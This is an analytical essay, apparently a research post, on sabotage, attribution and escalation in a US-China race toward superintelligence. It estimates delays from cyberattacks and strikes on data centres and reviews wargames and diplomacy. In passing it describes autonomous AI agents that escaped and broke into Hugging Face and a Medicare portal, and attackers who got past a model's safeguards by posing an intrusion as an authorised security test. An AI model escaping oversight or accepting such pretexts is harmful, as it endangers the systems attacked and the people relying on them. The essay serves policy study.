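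The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the Medicare breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems taking hostile action without a political decision. The news broke on the second day of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, so any explanation needed could be given in person. A similar discovery in a Chinese data centre during a crisis over Taiwan would be much more dangerous.

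#### The same signs, with people behind them

Taiwan's government suffered an AI-run attack in early July, around the same time as the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), up to eight agents worked for four days, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream, the Israeli firm that analysed the attack, couldn't determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but didn't say who was responsible.

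Many people will suspect China, given how often it hacks Taiwan. To the victim, though, this attack looked a lot like the Hugging Face attack, with autonomous agents working for days and an unknown model behind them. Someone got past the model's safeguards by falsely describing the attack as an authorised security test, which suggests that people were in charge. A victim without access to the attackers' instructions might never see such evidence.

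These cases also give a real saboteur a better excuse. If investigators traced an attack on an AI project to a rival country, that country's government could say that a company's experimental agent had escaped. The cases are precedents for that claim, which would have sounded absurd before 2026.

### How long it has taken to name a state

States have managed to hide deliberate operations for years. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had been spreading for at least a year before researchers publicly identified it in 2010. American press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel in 2012, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

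A more recent example is a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY. Its employer's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army, according to Lee. The group operated from May 2018 until June 2026, and in September 2024 it hacked US Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. The Justice Department seized its domains in August 2026, almost two years after those intrusions. American agencies may have identified the group much earlier and kept quiet while they watched it, so the seizure date is a better guide to when they were ready to present a public case than to when they knew who was responsible.

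Delays like these matter more in an AI race than in ordinary espionage. If the leading project is seven months ahead and an investigation takes two years, the victim will learn who sabotaged it long after the information could have changed the outcome.

Lohn expects AI to help defenders combine clues from more sources, perhaps quickly enough to act on them. Even if AI ran the whole attack, many clues would remain, such as who owned the computers it came from, who had a motive and what leaders said to one another. But if Russian and Chinese hackers both have AI write their code, the code won't help much in telling them apart. An attacker could also have AI imitate another country's methods.

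The risk of blaming the wrong country is particularly high in an AI race between two countries. Few governments have a strong motive to sabotage an American superintelligence project, so suspicion would fall on China almost at once. A third country that wanted to slow the Americans down could therefore expect China to be blamed for its attack.

Attribution also depends on where the attacker's AI runs. Lohn notes that when attackers have to use a model on a company's servers, the company can keep records for investigators. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases support this, since both companies found forgotten break-ins by searching their own records. An attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no such records with anyone else. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal incidents involving their products. Attacks that use the best American models may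 therefore become easier to attribute, while attacks that use open models, the obvious choice for an intelligence service that wants to stay hidden, may become harder to attribute.

### Does secrecy defeat deterrence?

A saboteur has good reasons to hide, but a government that wants to deter its rival has to warn it. *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to combine secrecy and warning, since it includes covert operations that degrade training runs and also recommends "clearly communicated escalation ladders".

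*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of a red line against training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. A rival won't learn that such a line exists from an unexplained fault in a training run, so its engineers will fix the fault and try again.

Hendrycks and Khoja's view that deterrence under MAIM doesn't need attribution holds up only if the victim realises that someone is sabotaging its project. A company that finds tampering in three training runs in a row might sensibly give up without learning who was responsible. If it instead puts each failure down to its own engineers' mistakes, it will probably hire better engineers and carry on.

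If small attacks are meant to clarify limits and lead to an agreement, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, the victim needs to know who attacked and why. Otherwise it doesn't know whose limit it has crossed or whom to negotiate with, and it can't be sure that stopping whatever provoked the attacks would end them.

Neither use of sabotage requires public proof. The attacker could deny the attack in public but admit it privately, giving details that only the culprit would know. The victim's leaders would get the warning without having to explain to voters why they weren't responding. Secrecy defeats deterrence if the victim never notices the attack, but a government can keep an attack secret from the public and still use it to threaten its rival.

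Privately admitting to an attack is risky for the attacker. Lohn points out that revealing too much about a cyber weapon lets the defender block it. He thinks people overstate this problem, however, because defenders already assume that a good enough team can get in eventually. The attacker could also reduce the risk by admitting only to a fault that the defender's engineers have already repaired.

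But once the victim knows that one fault was sabotage, it will suspect that other faults were too. In the earlier example, the company that expected sabotage took an unexplained login as near-proof of an attack, while the unsuspecting one thought it was probably harmless. A government that admits to one attack may be blamed for the next ordinary failure, even if it has stopped its attacks.

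## How much time an attack would gain

In the published scenarios and arguments, a government that gets away with sabotage gains anywhere from about ten days to more than four years.

| Work | Attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A year of Chinese cyberattacks on OpenBrain | About ten days |
| *AI 2027* | A year of American cyberattacks on DeepCent | About six weeks |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | American drones hit Chinese data centres | Too little to stop China's last training run |
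| Delaney | Whatever action China chooses | At least six months |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Powerful states block the supply of the best AI hardware | Months or years |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | TSMC's engineers destroy their factory during an invasion | More than four years to replace the factory |

The two AI 2027 figures are rough conversions of percentages in its security forecast, which doesn't state the converted figures. Delaney's six months is the shortest delay that would satisfy his second claim, and he doesn't tie it to a particular attack.

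### AI 2027's percentages in weeks

Dean forecasts how much sabotage slows each project's research, but he doesn't work out how late the projects end up. A simple way to do that is to read each percentage as lost speed, so that a project slowed by 10 percent for four months loses 0.4 months of work. Drawing straight lines between Dean's dates gives the following losses:

| Period | Average slowdown of DeepCent | Time DeepCent loses | Average slowdown of OpenBrain | Time OpenBrain loses |
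|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2026 to Apr 2027 | 2.5% | 0.10 months | 1.5% | 0.06 months |
| Apr to Aug 2027 | 6.5% | 0.26 months | 2.5% | 0.10 months |
| Aug to Dec 2027 | 25% | 1.00 months | 4% | 0.16 months |
| Whole year | | 1.36 months | | 0.32 months |

The Chinese project, DeepCent, loses about 1.4 months over the year, and the American one loses about ten days. DeepCent loses only 11 days through August. Nearly three-quarters of its loss comes in the last four months, when the story's AIs are far better at hacking than any that exist today.

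Assuming that the slowdown grows in a straight line between Dean's dates probably overstates the loss a little. If it grew by a constant percentage each month instead, DeepCent would lose about 1.2 months. The percentages apply only to research on algorithms, but this hardly changes the result because that research accounts for most of the project's progress, running four times faster than normal by April 2027 and 200 times faster by December.

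The United States may gain more time without attacking than it does in a year of the fictional cyberwar. According to Ahmed, pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, two more than their average of seven.

### What theft does to the gain

DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain until it steals Agent-2, and two months behind by August, so the theft gains it roughly four months. By then, American retaliation has delayed DeepCent by 11 days and Chinese attacks have delayed OpenBrain by five, a net gain of six days for the United States. Even by December the net gain is only about a month, a quarter of the lead lost to the theft.

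A country can also combine theft and sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, describes a sequence that national security professionals considered a very real possibility. An American company gets close to superintelligence, and China steals what it needs to reproduce the work. China then sabotages the company in a way it can deny, while Chinese companies finish developing superintelligence.

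An example with invented numbers shows why theft followed by sabotage would be effective. Suppose China is seven months behind and can delay the American project by two months. Sabotage alone would leave China five months behind. If it first stole enough to cut the gap to one month, the same delay would put it a month ahead.

The advantage might not last. If the United States discovered the sabotage and delayed the Chinese project by two months in return, China would be a month behind again. Both projects would have lost two months, and neither government would have gained anything.

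### Six weeks of training and three days of progress

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The AI Futures Project put the pause into its model of AI progress, and Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pause postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

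The loss is so small because research continues during the pause. Engineers can use the chips for smaller experiments, improve the models they already have, and start the next training run with better methods than they had six weeks earlier. A saboteur who ruined only a training run might gain less than a week, even after months of planning.

Delaying the use of finished models for research slows progress more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. According to Lifland, waiting 14 days with every new model would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that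 a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

The delays to white-collar automation and superintelligence are longer than a single wait because the company waits again with every new model, and each wait slows the research that leads to the next model. Gould and Bostock stress that the delay is still modest, since researchers can keep using their best approved model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

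A saboteur could therefore gain more by making a company distrust its new models than by stopping one training run. If the company found tampering even once and then spent an extra two weeks checking every later model, it would impose on itself a delay similar to Anthropic's waiting period. In AI 2027, DeepCent similarly loses time by repeatedly testing its training data.

#### Why a voluntary pause is an imperfect guide

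Anthropic chose when to pause and kept its staff and chips busy. An attack would come without warning, and engineers might have to stop other work to find out what had happened. If the attack disabled the data centre, the experiments would stop along with the training run. In the worst case, all research would stop for six weeks, setting the project back by close to six weeks.

An attack could also cause a shorter delay than the pause. A company that has been attacked would probably try to make up the lost time, perhaps with government money and borrowed chips, while a company that pauses to improve safety isn't trying to catch up. If the attack hit only one company, American progress as a whole would slow even less, because that company's closest competitors are only a month or two behind.

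The figure of two to three days also comes from a model, and nobody has yet been able to compare it with actual events. It is mainly useful for showing that downtime and delay can differ by a factor of 15 or more.

Covert tampering can delay a company longer than a power cut. Companies regularly save copies of a model during training, so after a power cut they can restart from the latest copy and lose little. If an intruder corrupted the training data in the second week of a 12-week run and nobody noticed until the end, every copy from the last ten weeks would be suspect, and the company would have to repeat most of the run. But it would have been doing other research during those ten weeks, so the delay would be much shorter than ten weeks.

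### How concentrated the chips are

Whether bombs could gain more time depends on how much of a country's compute an attacker could destroy at once. In AI 2027, one Chinese site holds 40 percent of the country's AI compute by the time the American cyberattacks begin, a far larger share than any real Chinese site holds.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its buildings, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out which chips would fill them. They estimate that the campus has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

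The campus is one of China's largest AI data centres, though two others are probably as large or slightly larger. By August it had used about 11 percent of Huawei's stock of 910C chips. China also has older Huawei chips and Nvidia chips, so the campus must hold less than 11 percent of the country's AI compute. Destroying it completely would still leave China with about nine-tenths of that compute.

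The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Destroying it would eliminate far more chips in one operation, but the United States also has far more chips elsewhere, belonging to several competing companies.

The study also suggests that commercial images could help a military planner rule out targets. Part of the Huawei campus has nearly identical buildings with far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye conclude that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Finding every important site would be harder. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres of all kinds, run by over 60 operators, and noted that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

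They put China's total at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts for the United States. The United States therefore has little more than twice China's electrical capacity, but seven to nine times its AI compute. China lacks advanced chips much more than it lacks places to put them, though an ordinary data centre would need much more power and cooling before it could house AI servers.

### From destroyed chips to lost months

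Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth about one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, permanently losing half its compute would set a country back about four to seven months. Losing 11 percent would set it back about three to five weeks, so destroying the Huawei campus would set China back less than that.

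But the loss wouldn't be permanent, because factories would keep making chips. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year (an assumed rate). Call today's stock 1, so that after *t* years the country would normally have 2^t. An attack today destroys a share *f*, but new chips arrive as planned, so the country has 2^t − f instead. The extra time it needs to reach a stock *L* times as large as today's is

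delay in years = log₂(1 + f/L).

| Share of compute destroyed | Delay in returning to today's compute | Delay in reaching twice today's compute | Delay in reaching four times today's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 months | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |
| 50% | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | 2.0 months |
| 90% | 11.1 months | 6.4 months | 3.5 months |

The delay shrinks because new chips soon outnumber the destroyed ones. Even if an attacker destroyed 90 percent of a country's compute, the country would reach four times its present stock only three and a half months late. Faster growth would shorten the delay further. The calculation assumes that the country has somewhere to put the new chips and that investors or the government keep paying for them after the attack.

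A government could also give its leading project a larger share of the compute that survives an attack. Suppose the project uses 25 of the country's 100 units of compute, and an attack destroys 60 units, spread evenly, leaving the project with 10. If the government then gives it all 40 surviving units, the project has more compute than before the attack. This would hurt the other companies and their customers, and a government might never dare to do it in peacetime. The President does something similar in AI 2027's slowdown ending, and an attack on American soil would be a much stronger reason to do it.

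#### Attacking the supply of new chips

If the attacker also destroyed the chip factories, the stock of chips wouldn't recover on schedule, and the delay could last as long as it took to rebuild them, as in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*. In any case, China would take longer than the United States to replace the same number of chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. But Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan, so a war there could remove most of the US advantage.

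Even this would slow AI research rather than stop it, as it did in Intelligence Rising. The existing chips would still work, and researchers could find ways to use them more efficiently.

Destroying a chip factory would gain more time if the United States were five years from superintelligence than if it were two months away, when the chips it needs would already be in its data centres. Five years out, most of those chips don't exist yet, and the attack would prevent many of them from being made. The attack that gains the most time therefore works best before anyone has much evidence that it is necessary, when a leader would find it hardest to justify.

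### How long repairs would take

The most alarming published claim about repairs comes from Harris and Harris, who visited a large AI data centre with former special forces operators. They asked its security lead how long the site would take to get back online after a strike on one key component, and were told "A year? Six months at least." One of the operators thought such a strike on the $2 billion facility would cost less than $20,000.

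The estimate is plausible because many important data centre parts have order backlogs lasting years, and China makes a lot of them. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, reports a warning that China could delay replacements, particularly if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Harris and Harris think such delays would be hard to distinguish from ordinary shortages. China might therefore be able to prolong an outage without attacking again.

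Still, the figure is one person's spoken answer about one building, and the public version of the report leaves out the details other engineers would need to check the figure. Harris and Harris say that simple, cheap additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack, and that special government authority could considerably shorten the wait for parts. A president who believed the country was in a race to superintelligence would probably use that authority, even if it meant taking equipment intended for a hospital or another company.

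They told Perrigo about a real attack on a similar data centre. It targeted a component whose loss would have shut the whole site down for months, but it failed. They didn't say who was responsible. If the account is accurate, at least one attacker has already looked for this kind of weakness.

Taking a site offline for a year can delay an AI project by much less than a year. If the site holds a fifth of a company's compute, the formula above gives a delay of about three months in returning to today's compute and under two months in reaching twice that amount. The delay might be shorter if the chips survived and the company could move them. It would be much longer for a small company with nearly all its compute at one site.

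### Bombed data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. The AI Futures Project's scenario about an Iranian drone attack had also put the target in the Emirates. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

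The bombing shows that a state would attack a commercial data centre, but it provides much less evidence about how much time an attack would gain. The two countries were already at war, and the sites were part of Amazon's general cloud business in the region, far from the main American training centres. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a month later, so the damage had no obvious effect on frontier AI development in the United States. Nobody has tried to attack the largest American sites, which would be a very different operation.

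### Why cyberattacks have achieved so little

Sulmeyer (2026), in the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that cyberattacks have almost never had the strategic effects that people have expected for decades. Strategic effects are broad and lasting ones that change the course of a conflict. When Russian hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine, for example, engineers restored it within hours. Iran installed more centrifuges after Stuxnet broke some of them.

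Sulmeyer gives three reasons. Attackers have found it hard to predict with confidence what their operations would do. Complicated secrecy rules have hindered them. They have also struggled to assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

A leader who needs to delay a rival's AI project by six months wants to know in advance whether an attack will delay it by six months or six days. The answer depends on backups, spare parts and research plans that the victim keeps secret. The people who understand AI training best mostly work for private companies and may not be allowed to know about the operation. Attacking several well-defended projects at once would also require many skilled hackers.

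AI should help most with the shortage of experts, which Sulmeyer considers the main limit so far. There is already some evidence that it can. *America's Endangered AI* (2026) describes how Chinese operators used Anthropic's models against around 30 companies, agencies and institutions in 2025. Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. Sulmeyer also expects AI to affect the other two limits, though not equally.

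This partly supports Dean's forecast that sabotage will become much more effective as AI improves. But his measure, the hacking horizon, covers only skill, which is one of the three limits. An AI that could break into almost any network might still be unable to predict how many weeks the damage would last. That matters more to a government that needs to be sure of a particular delay than to one trying to do as much harm as it can, as the United States does in AI 2027.

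### Days, months or years

The following delays to a leading national AI effort seem plausible on this evidence. They are judgements rather than measurements and assume the victim keeps racing.

| Attack | Plausible delay | What could make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| One covert cyberattack on a training run | Days to a few weeks | The victim stops trusting its own models |
| A year of covert and open cyberattacks | Weeks, or a month or two with much better AI | The attacker's AI is far ahead of the defender's |
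| An open cyberattack on one data centre's power or cooling | Days to weeks | It destroys parts that take months to replace |
| A kinetic strike on one large site | Weeks to about two months, although the site may be down for a year | The leading project has most of its compute there |
| Kinetic strikes on most of a country's AI compute | Several months to a year | The attacker keeps hitting new sites |
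| Destruction of the main chip factories | Years, if it happens early | No other factory can take over |

The same delay helps the leader more than the country behind. If a leader with a seven-month lead delays its rival by two months, it has more time to test its AI or negotiate. A country seven months behind gains very little from delaying the leader by two months, unless it has first closed most of the gap by stealing the leader's work or expects to use the time to get a deal.

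China would need a delay of more than seven months to overtake the United States by sabotage alone. No plausible cyberattack in the table would cause a delay that long. Strikes on most American AI compute might, but China would have to hit many sites on the American mainland, as the RAND strategists objected, and its own projects would have to survive the response. Delaney's six-month threshold is almost as hard to reach. If China could cause a six-month delay only by bombing the American mainland or destroying Taiwan's chip factories, his estimate of a 60 percent chance that it would act looks too high.

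## How far the conflict would escalate

In AI 2027, the conflict over AI becomes a long cyberwar. Under MAIM, it stops at mutual restraint, and in some other scenarios and games it ends in the open use of force.

| Depiction | What the losing side fears | What gets attacked | Is there a deal? | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Lasting American dominance | Computers, with no reported deaths | Yes, but America refuses it in one ending | A long cyberwar |
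| MAIM | The end of its power or survival | Training runs, with data centres as a last resort | Yes, if both sides accept limits | Restraint, if the threat works |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | Lasting Chinese dominance | Data centres inside China | None that prevents the attack | Drone attacks, then surrender |
| Intelligence Rising | Loss of independence | Research first, and sometimes military targets | Rarely, and someone usually cheats | War in some games |

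In all four scenarios, the losing side expects to lose almost everything, so the stakes alone can't explain why the outcomes differ. How far the conflict escalates depends heavily on whether leaders see a cyberattack as a step towards war or as a substitute for it.

### Cyberattacks in ordinary crises

Most research supports the second view. According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), studies using historical data, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or in war.

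Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano ran one of the larger surveys, published as the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). About 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel advised an invented country, Green, in a territorial crisis with its rival, Purple. Both countries had nuclear weapons. The researchers varied whether the crisis involved a cyber incident and whether Green could respond with cyber operations, which made four versions. They got 2,993 usable answers:

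| Respondents | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Among Americans, support for escalation stayed between 8.4 and 11 percent in all four versions. Cyber options seemed to replace some military threats. Without cyber options, 110 Americans chose a show of force as a proportional response, compared with 66 in the equally large group that had them.

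In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone and attacked ships, the United States made a similar choice, responding with a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes.

Jensen and Valeriano suggest two reasons why so few people chose to escalate: both countries had nuclear weapons, and the respondents were hearing about the crisis for the first time. The second is a problem for anyone applying the results to AI 2027, where the attacks go on for months. Suppose each serious attack has a 2 percent chance of leading to war (an invented figure). After 30 attacks, the chance that at least one has done so is

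1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45.

Leaders might get used to repeated attacks, which would lower the risk of escalation from each new one, or they might lose patience. A survey in which respondents make only one decision can't show which is more likely.

### Whether people die

In a separate survey experiment, members of the American public said whether they would support air strikes in retaliation for an attack on an American power plant. Slides by Jacquelyn Schneider, published by NSI (2018), describe nine versions of the attack, each using cyber, conventional or nuclear means and causing economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout.

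A 2019 study by Sarah Kreps and Schneider, summarised in *Responding to Uncertainty*, found that the public is less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Hacking a data centre's power supply might therefore produce less public pressure for war than bombing it, even if the site stayed offline for just as long.

The experiment suggests that Americans treat a hack of their own infrastructure differently from a bombing. It can't show how much location matters, because the target was on American soil in all nine versions.

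Deaths could weaken that restraint. An earlier experiment by Kreps and Das (2017), in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, found that American casualties greatly increased support for retaliation. Atherton's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes another study in which the public generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but wanted harsher responses as the damage grew.

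AI projects are unusual targets because an attacker can do great strategic damage without killing many people. Ruining a training run kills nobody, and a data centre has few staff for its size. But a power failure meant for a data centre could spread to a hospital, which the attacker may not be able to predict. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, where 26 people died, players who suspected China called the cyberattack an act of war.

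Public opinion is also only one influence on a president. A leader who thought the country was about to lose its independence might attack without public support, or keep the reason for the attack secret.

### A cyberweapon that seems sure to work

The experiment closest to an AI race is a wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). The researchers gave some teams a cyberweapon more powerful than any they thought likely to exist, to test whether even an extreme advantage would change how people behaved.

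The game had 580 players in 115 teams. About 71 percent were American, and 56 percent had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups:

- Some could hack the rival's nuclear command system and temporarily stop it from launching.
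- Some learned that the rival could do this to them.
- Some had both the weapon and the weakness.
- Some had neither.

Teams chose from 16 actions in each of two scenarios. In the first, they relied mostly on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves. A third of the teams put their nuclear forces on alert, but none used nuclear weapons.

In the second scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. 85 percent of teams ordered air attacks and 81 percent went on nuclear alert, but only 9 percent used nuclear weapons. Every team that did so had the cyberweapon. Among teams with the cyberweapon and no weakness of their own, 21 percent used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of teams with both. The exact percentages don't mean much, because each group had fewer than 30 teams and only about nine teams in total used nuclear weapons.

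The written plans are better evidence of how the weapon affected players' choices. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Twenty would rely on hacking, 19 would combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four would attack without hacking. Many players considered hacking less escalatory, but it encouraged some of them to take steps they might otherwise have thought too dangerous.

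Players also trusted the weapon more than their briefing justified. In the second scenario, over 30 percent of the teams that didn't have it still included it in their plans.

By contrast, many players on teams that knew their own nuclear command was vulnerable, and had no such weapon themselves, said this made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. But some of these teams responded by giving junior commanders or automatic systems the authority to launch them, which makes an accidental war more likely.

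Confidence was more dangerous than fear in these games, although fear can lead a government to strike first in Root's model. A government whose AI had just become much better at hacking would resemble the teams with the cyberweapon, and it would probably be the leader in the AI race rather than the desperate loser that most stories focus on. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the President similarly decides to race for outright victory once America is ahead again and its cyberattacks are working.

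The experiment had no opponents, so teams never found out how the other side would respond to their plans. They might have become much more careful at the first sign that a cyberweapon had failed.

### When defeat looks permanent

Teams in Schneider and colleagues' games mostly wanted to restore the situation that existed before the crisis. That wouldn't help a country losing an AI race, because it would still be losing. It needs the leading country to slow down or share power.

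A limited cyberattack can calm an ordinary dispute because both governments expect the relationship to continue. A president can answer the loss of a drone with a small operation, claim to have responded, and leave the larger disagreement for later. But if the president expects a rival to become permanently dominant within three months, there may be no later chance to settle that disagreement.

The main explanation for past restraint, that cyberattacks have had limited impact, also applies poorly to sabotage in an AI race. According to a review of the debate in War on the Rocks, scholars who doubt that cyberattacks will lead to war point to this limited impact and to how states have used such attacks so far. An attack with limited impact would gain a government only days or weeks in an AI race. One that set a rival back six months would be far more damaging than most of the attacks these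 scholars have studied, and the victim would have much more reason to respond with force.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. Its four mechanisms include "Pressure Release" and "Spark". The same intrusion into an American AI company might therefore lead to a diplomatic complaint in a quiet year but military retaliation during a blockade of Taiwan.

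*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that a state might misread an intrusion meant only for spying as preparation for an attack and strike first. MAIM requires states to monitor each other closely, which would give each side more intrusions to misread.

An attack on AI might also affect more than research. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* warns that highly centralised command networks can tempt an enemy to escalate deliberately, while complex and entangled networks make unintended escalation more likely. If an army ran its AI in the same data centres as the country's AGI project, its generals could mistake an attack on the research for the start of a war.

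There are still reasons to expect some restraint. In Schneider and colleagues' second scenario, 91 percent of teams didn't use nuclear weapons, even though they faced an invasion and a possible nuclear strike. A country losing an AI race would have the same reasons to fear nuclear war and would face a less certain threat.

Officials may also be slow to see a rival's AI as that kind of threat. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 in which players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a rival great power. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far the rival had built AI into its national security system, but this had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

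The AI in those games was a tool for running a military and was far less powerful than superintelligence. The result doesn't show what officials would do if they believed defeat was permanent, but it suggests that someone would first have to convince them that it was. Researchers could learn more by staging the same cyberattack for every team and telling only half of the teams that the rival's lead in AI would last forever.

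### Congress plays against an AI Beijing

On 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played the American side in CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise. Their opponent was an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Jensen, who ran the 2019 survey with Valeriano, co-wrote CSIS's account of the exercise.

The game was set in summer 2027. China was holding its largest military exercise around Taiwan, effectively cutting the island off, and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on transport networks the US military would need. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten kinds of target. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as AI software for planning shipments. A side won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent.

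The members of Congress spread out their defences, so the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. Trains and aircraft kept running. In the second move, the agent attacked the ports again, along with the software and computer services that connect shipping companies to their customers. In the third, it corrupted the data in AI-enabled logistics software.

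According to CSIS, the agent's strategy depended more on causing delay than on permanent damage. A few days' delay would hardly affect an AI race but could matter a great deal to a military trying to reach Taiwan. American leaders would also spend those days working out whether China was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking.

The exercise is good evidence that attacks on American soil can serve a strategy short of war. It is much weaker evidence that such attacks would not escalate to war, because the American players' moves were about where to defend. CSIS suggests that future games vary the risk of escalation and the amount of warning.

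Organisers of a separate Taiwan exercise reached a similar conclusion about the threat. They want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without causing open war, DiMolfetta reported in October (*Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*, 2026). To avoid open war, China would have to judge correctly how much disruption the United States would accept.

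### The false report about a Chinese ship

An incident in spring 2026 shows how AI could bring the United States and China closer to war without either government attacking the other's AI. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN made the incident public on 18 September in an investigation titled *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

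The report was false. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the analyst used a language model to generate the intelligence report itself.

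The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources, as summarised in the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, described plans for armed troops to board it, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. The mistake came to light before the operation took place. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying.

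One anonymous source said the report had "almost started a war", but troops never boarded the ship, and if they had, China might have protested rather than used force. The preparations are still alarming, because the military had acted on a serious accusation against a nuclear power before anyone had properly checked it.

The AI made a mistake, a person passed it on, and that person's organisation treated the error as intelligence. The AI didn't choose to deceive anyone or order the operation. This danger differs from that of the escaped agents, which broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal themselves.

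A report about a secret superintelligence project would be much harder to check than one about a ship, where troops can open the containers. An analyst who asks a chatbot to interpret satellite images and stolen documents may have no quick way to learn that its answer is wrong. The Jerusalem Post also reports, citing US officials, that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

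Somebody did catch the error in time, but a race in which leaders believed they had only days to act would leave less time to catch one.

### Whether a deal is available

The scenarios disagree about diplomacy almost as much as they do about war. In AI 2027, China's approach on arms control fails in August 2027. In reality, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing 15 months before that date, in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS considered the prospects for AI diplomacy better after the meeting.

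Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, The Jerusalem Post reported that the two leaders were expected to discuss AI. In early November, Robles and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* that Democratic congressman James Walkinshaw wanted the dialogue to continue. He argued that China's Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its systems "any more than we do".

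These talks make it harder to defend scenarios in which a losing government can only go to war or surrender. The two leaders were willing to discuss AI while their countries were competing over it. Their governments also share at least one interest, because the break-ins of 2026 gave both reason to worry about escaped agents, even if neither believes in superintelligence.

A deal about rogue agents would be much easier to reach than one that removed the losing country's reason to attack. The two governments could promise to warn each other about escaped agents without the leader giving up any of its lead. To reassure a country that feared permanent defeat, the leader would have to slow down, share its technology or give a believable guarantee of the loser's independence. CNAS recommends discussing the possible emergence of AGI with China, while also keeping American technology from helping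 Chinese AI. The second aim would make it difficult to offer China a share of the benefits.

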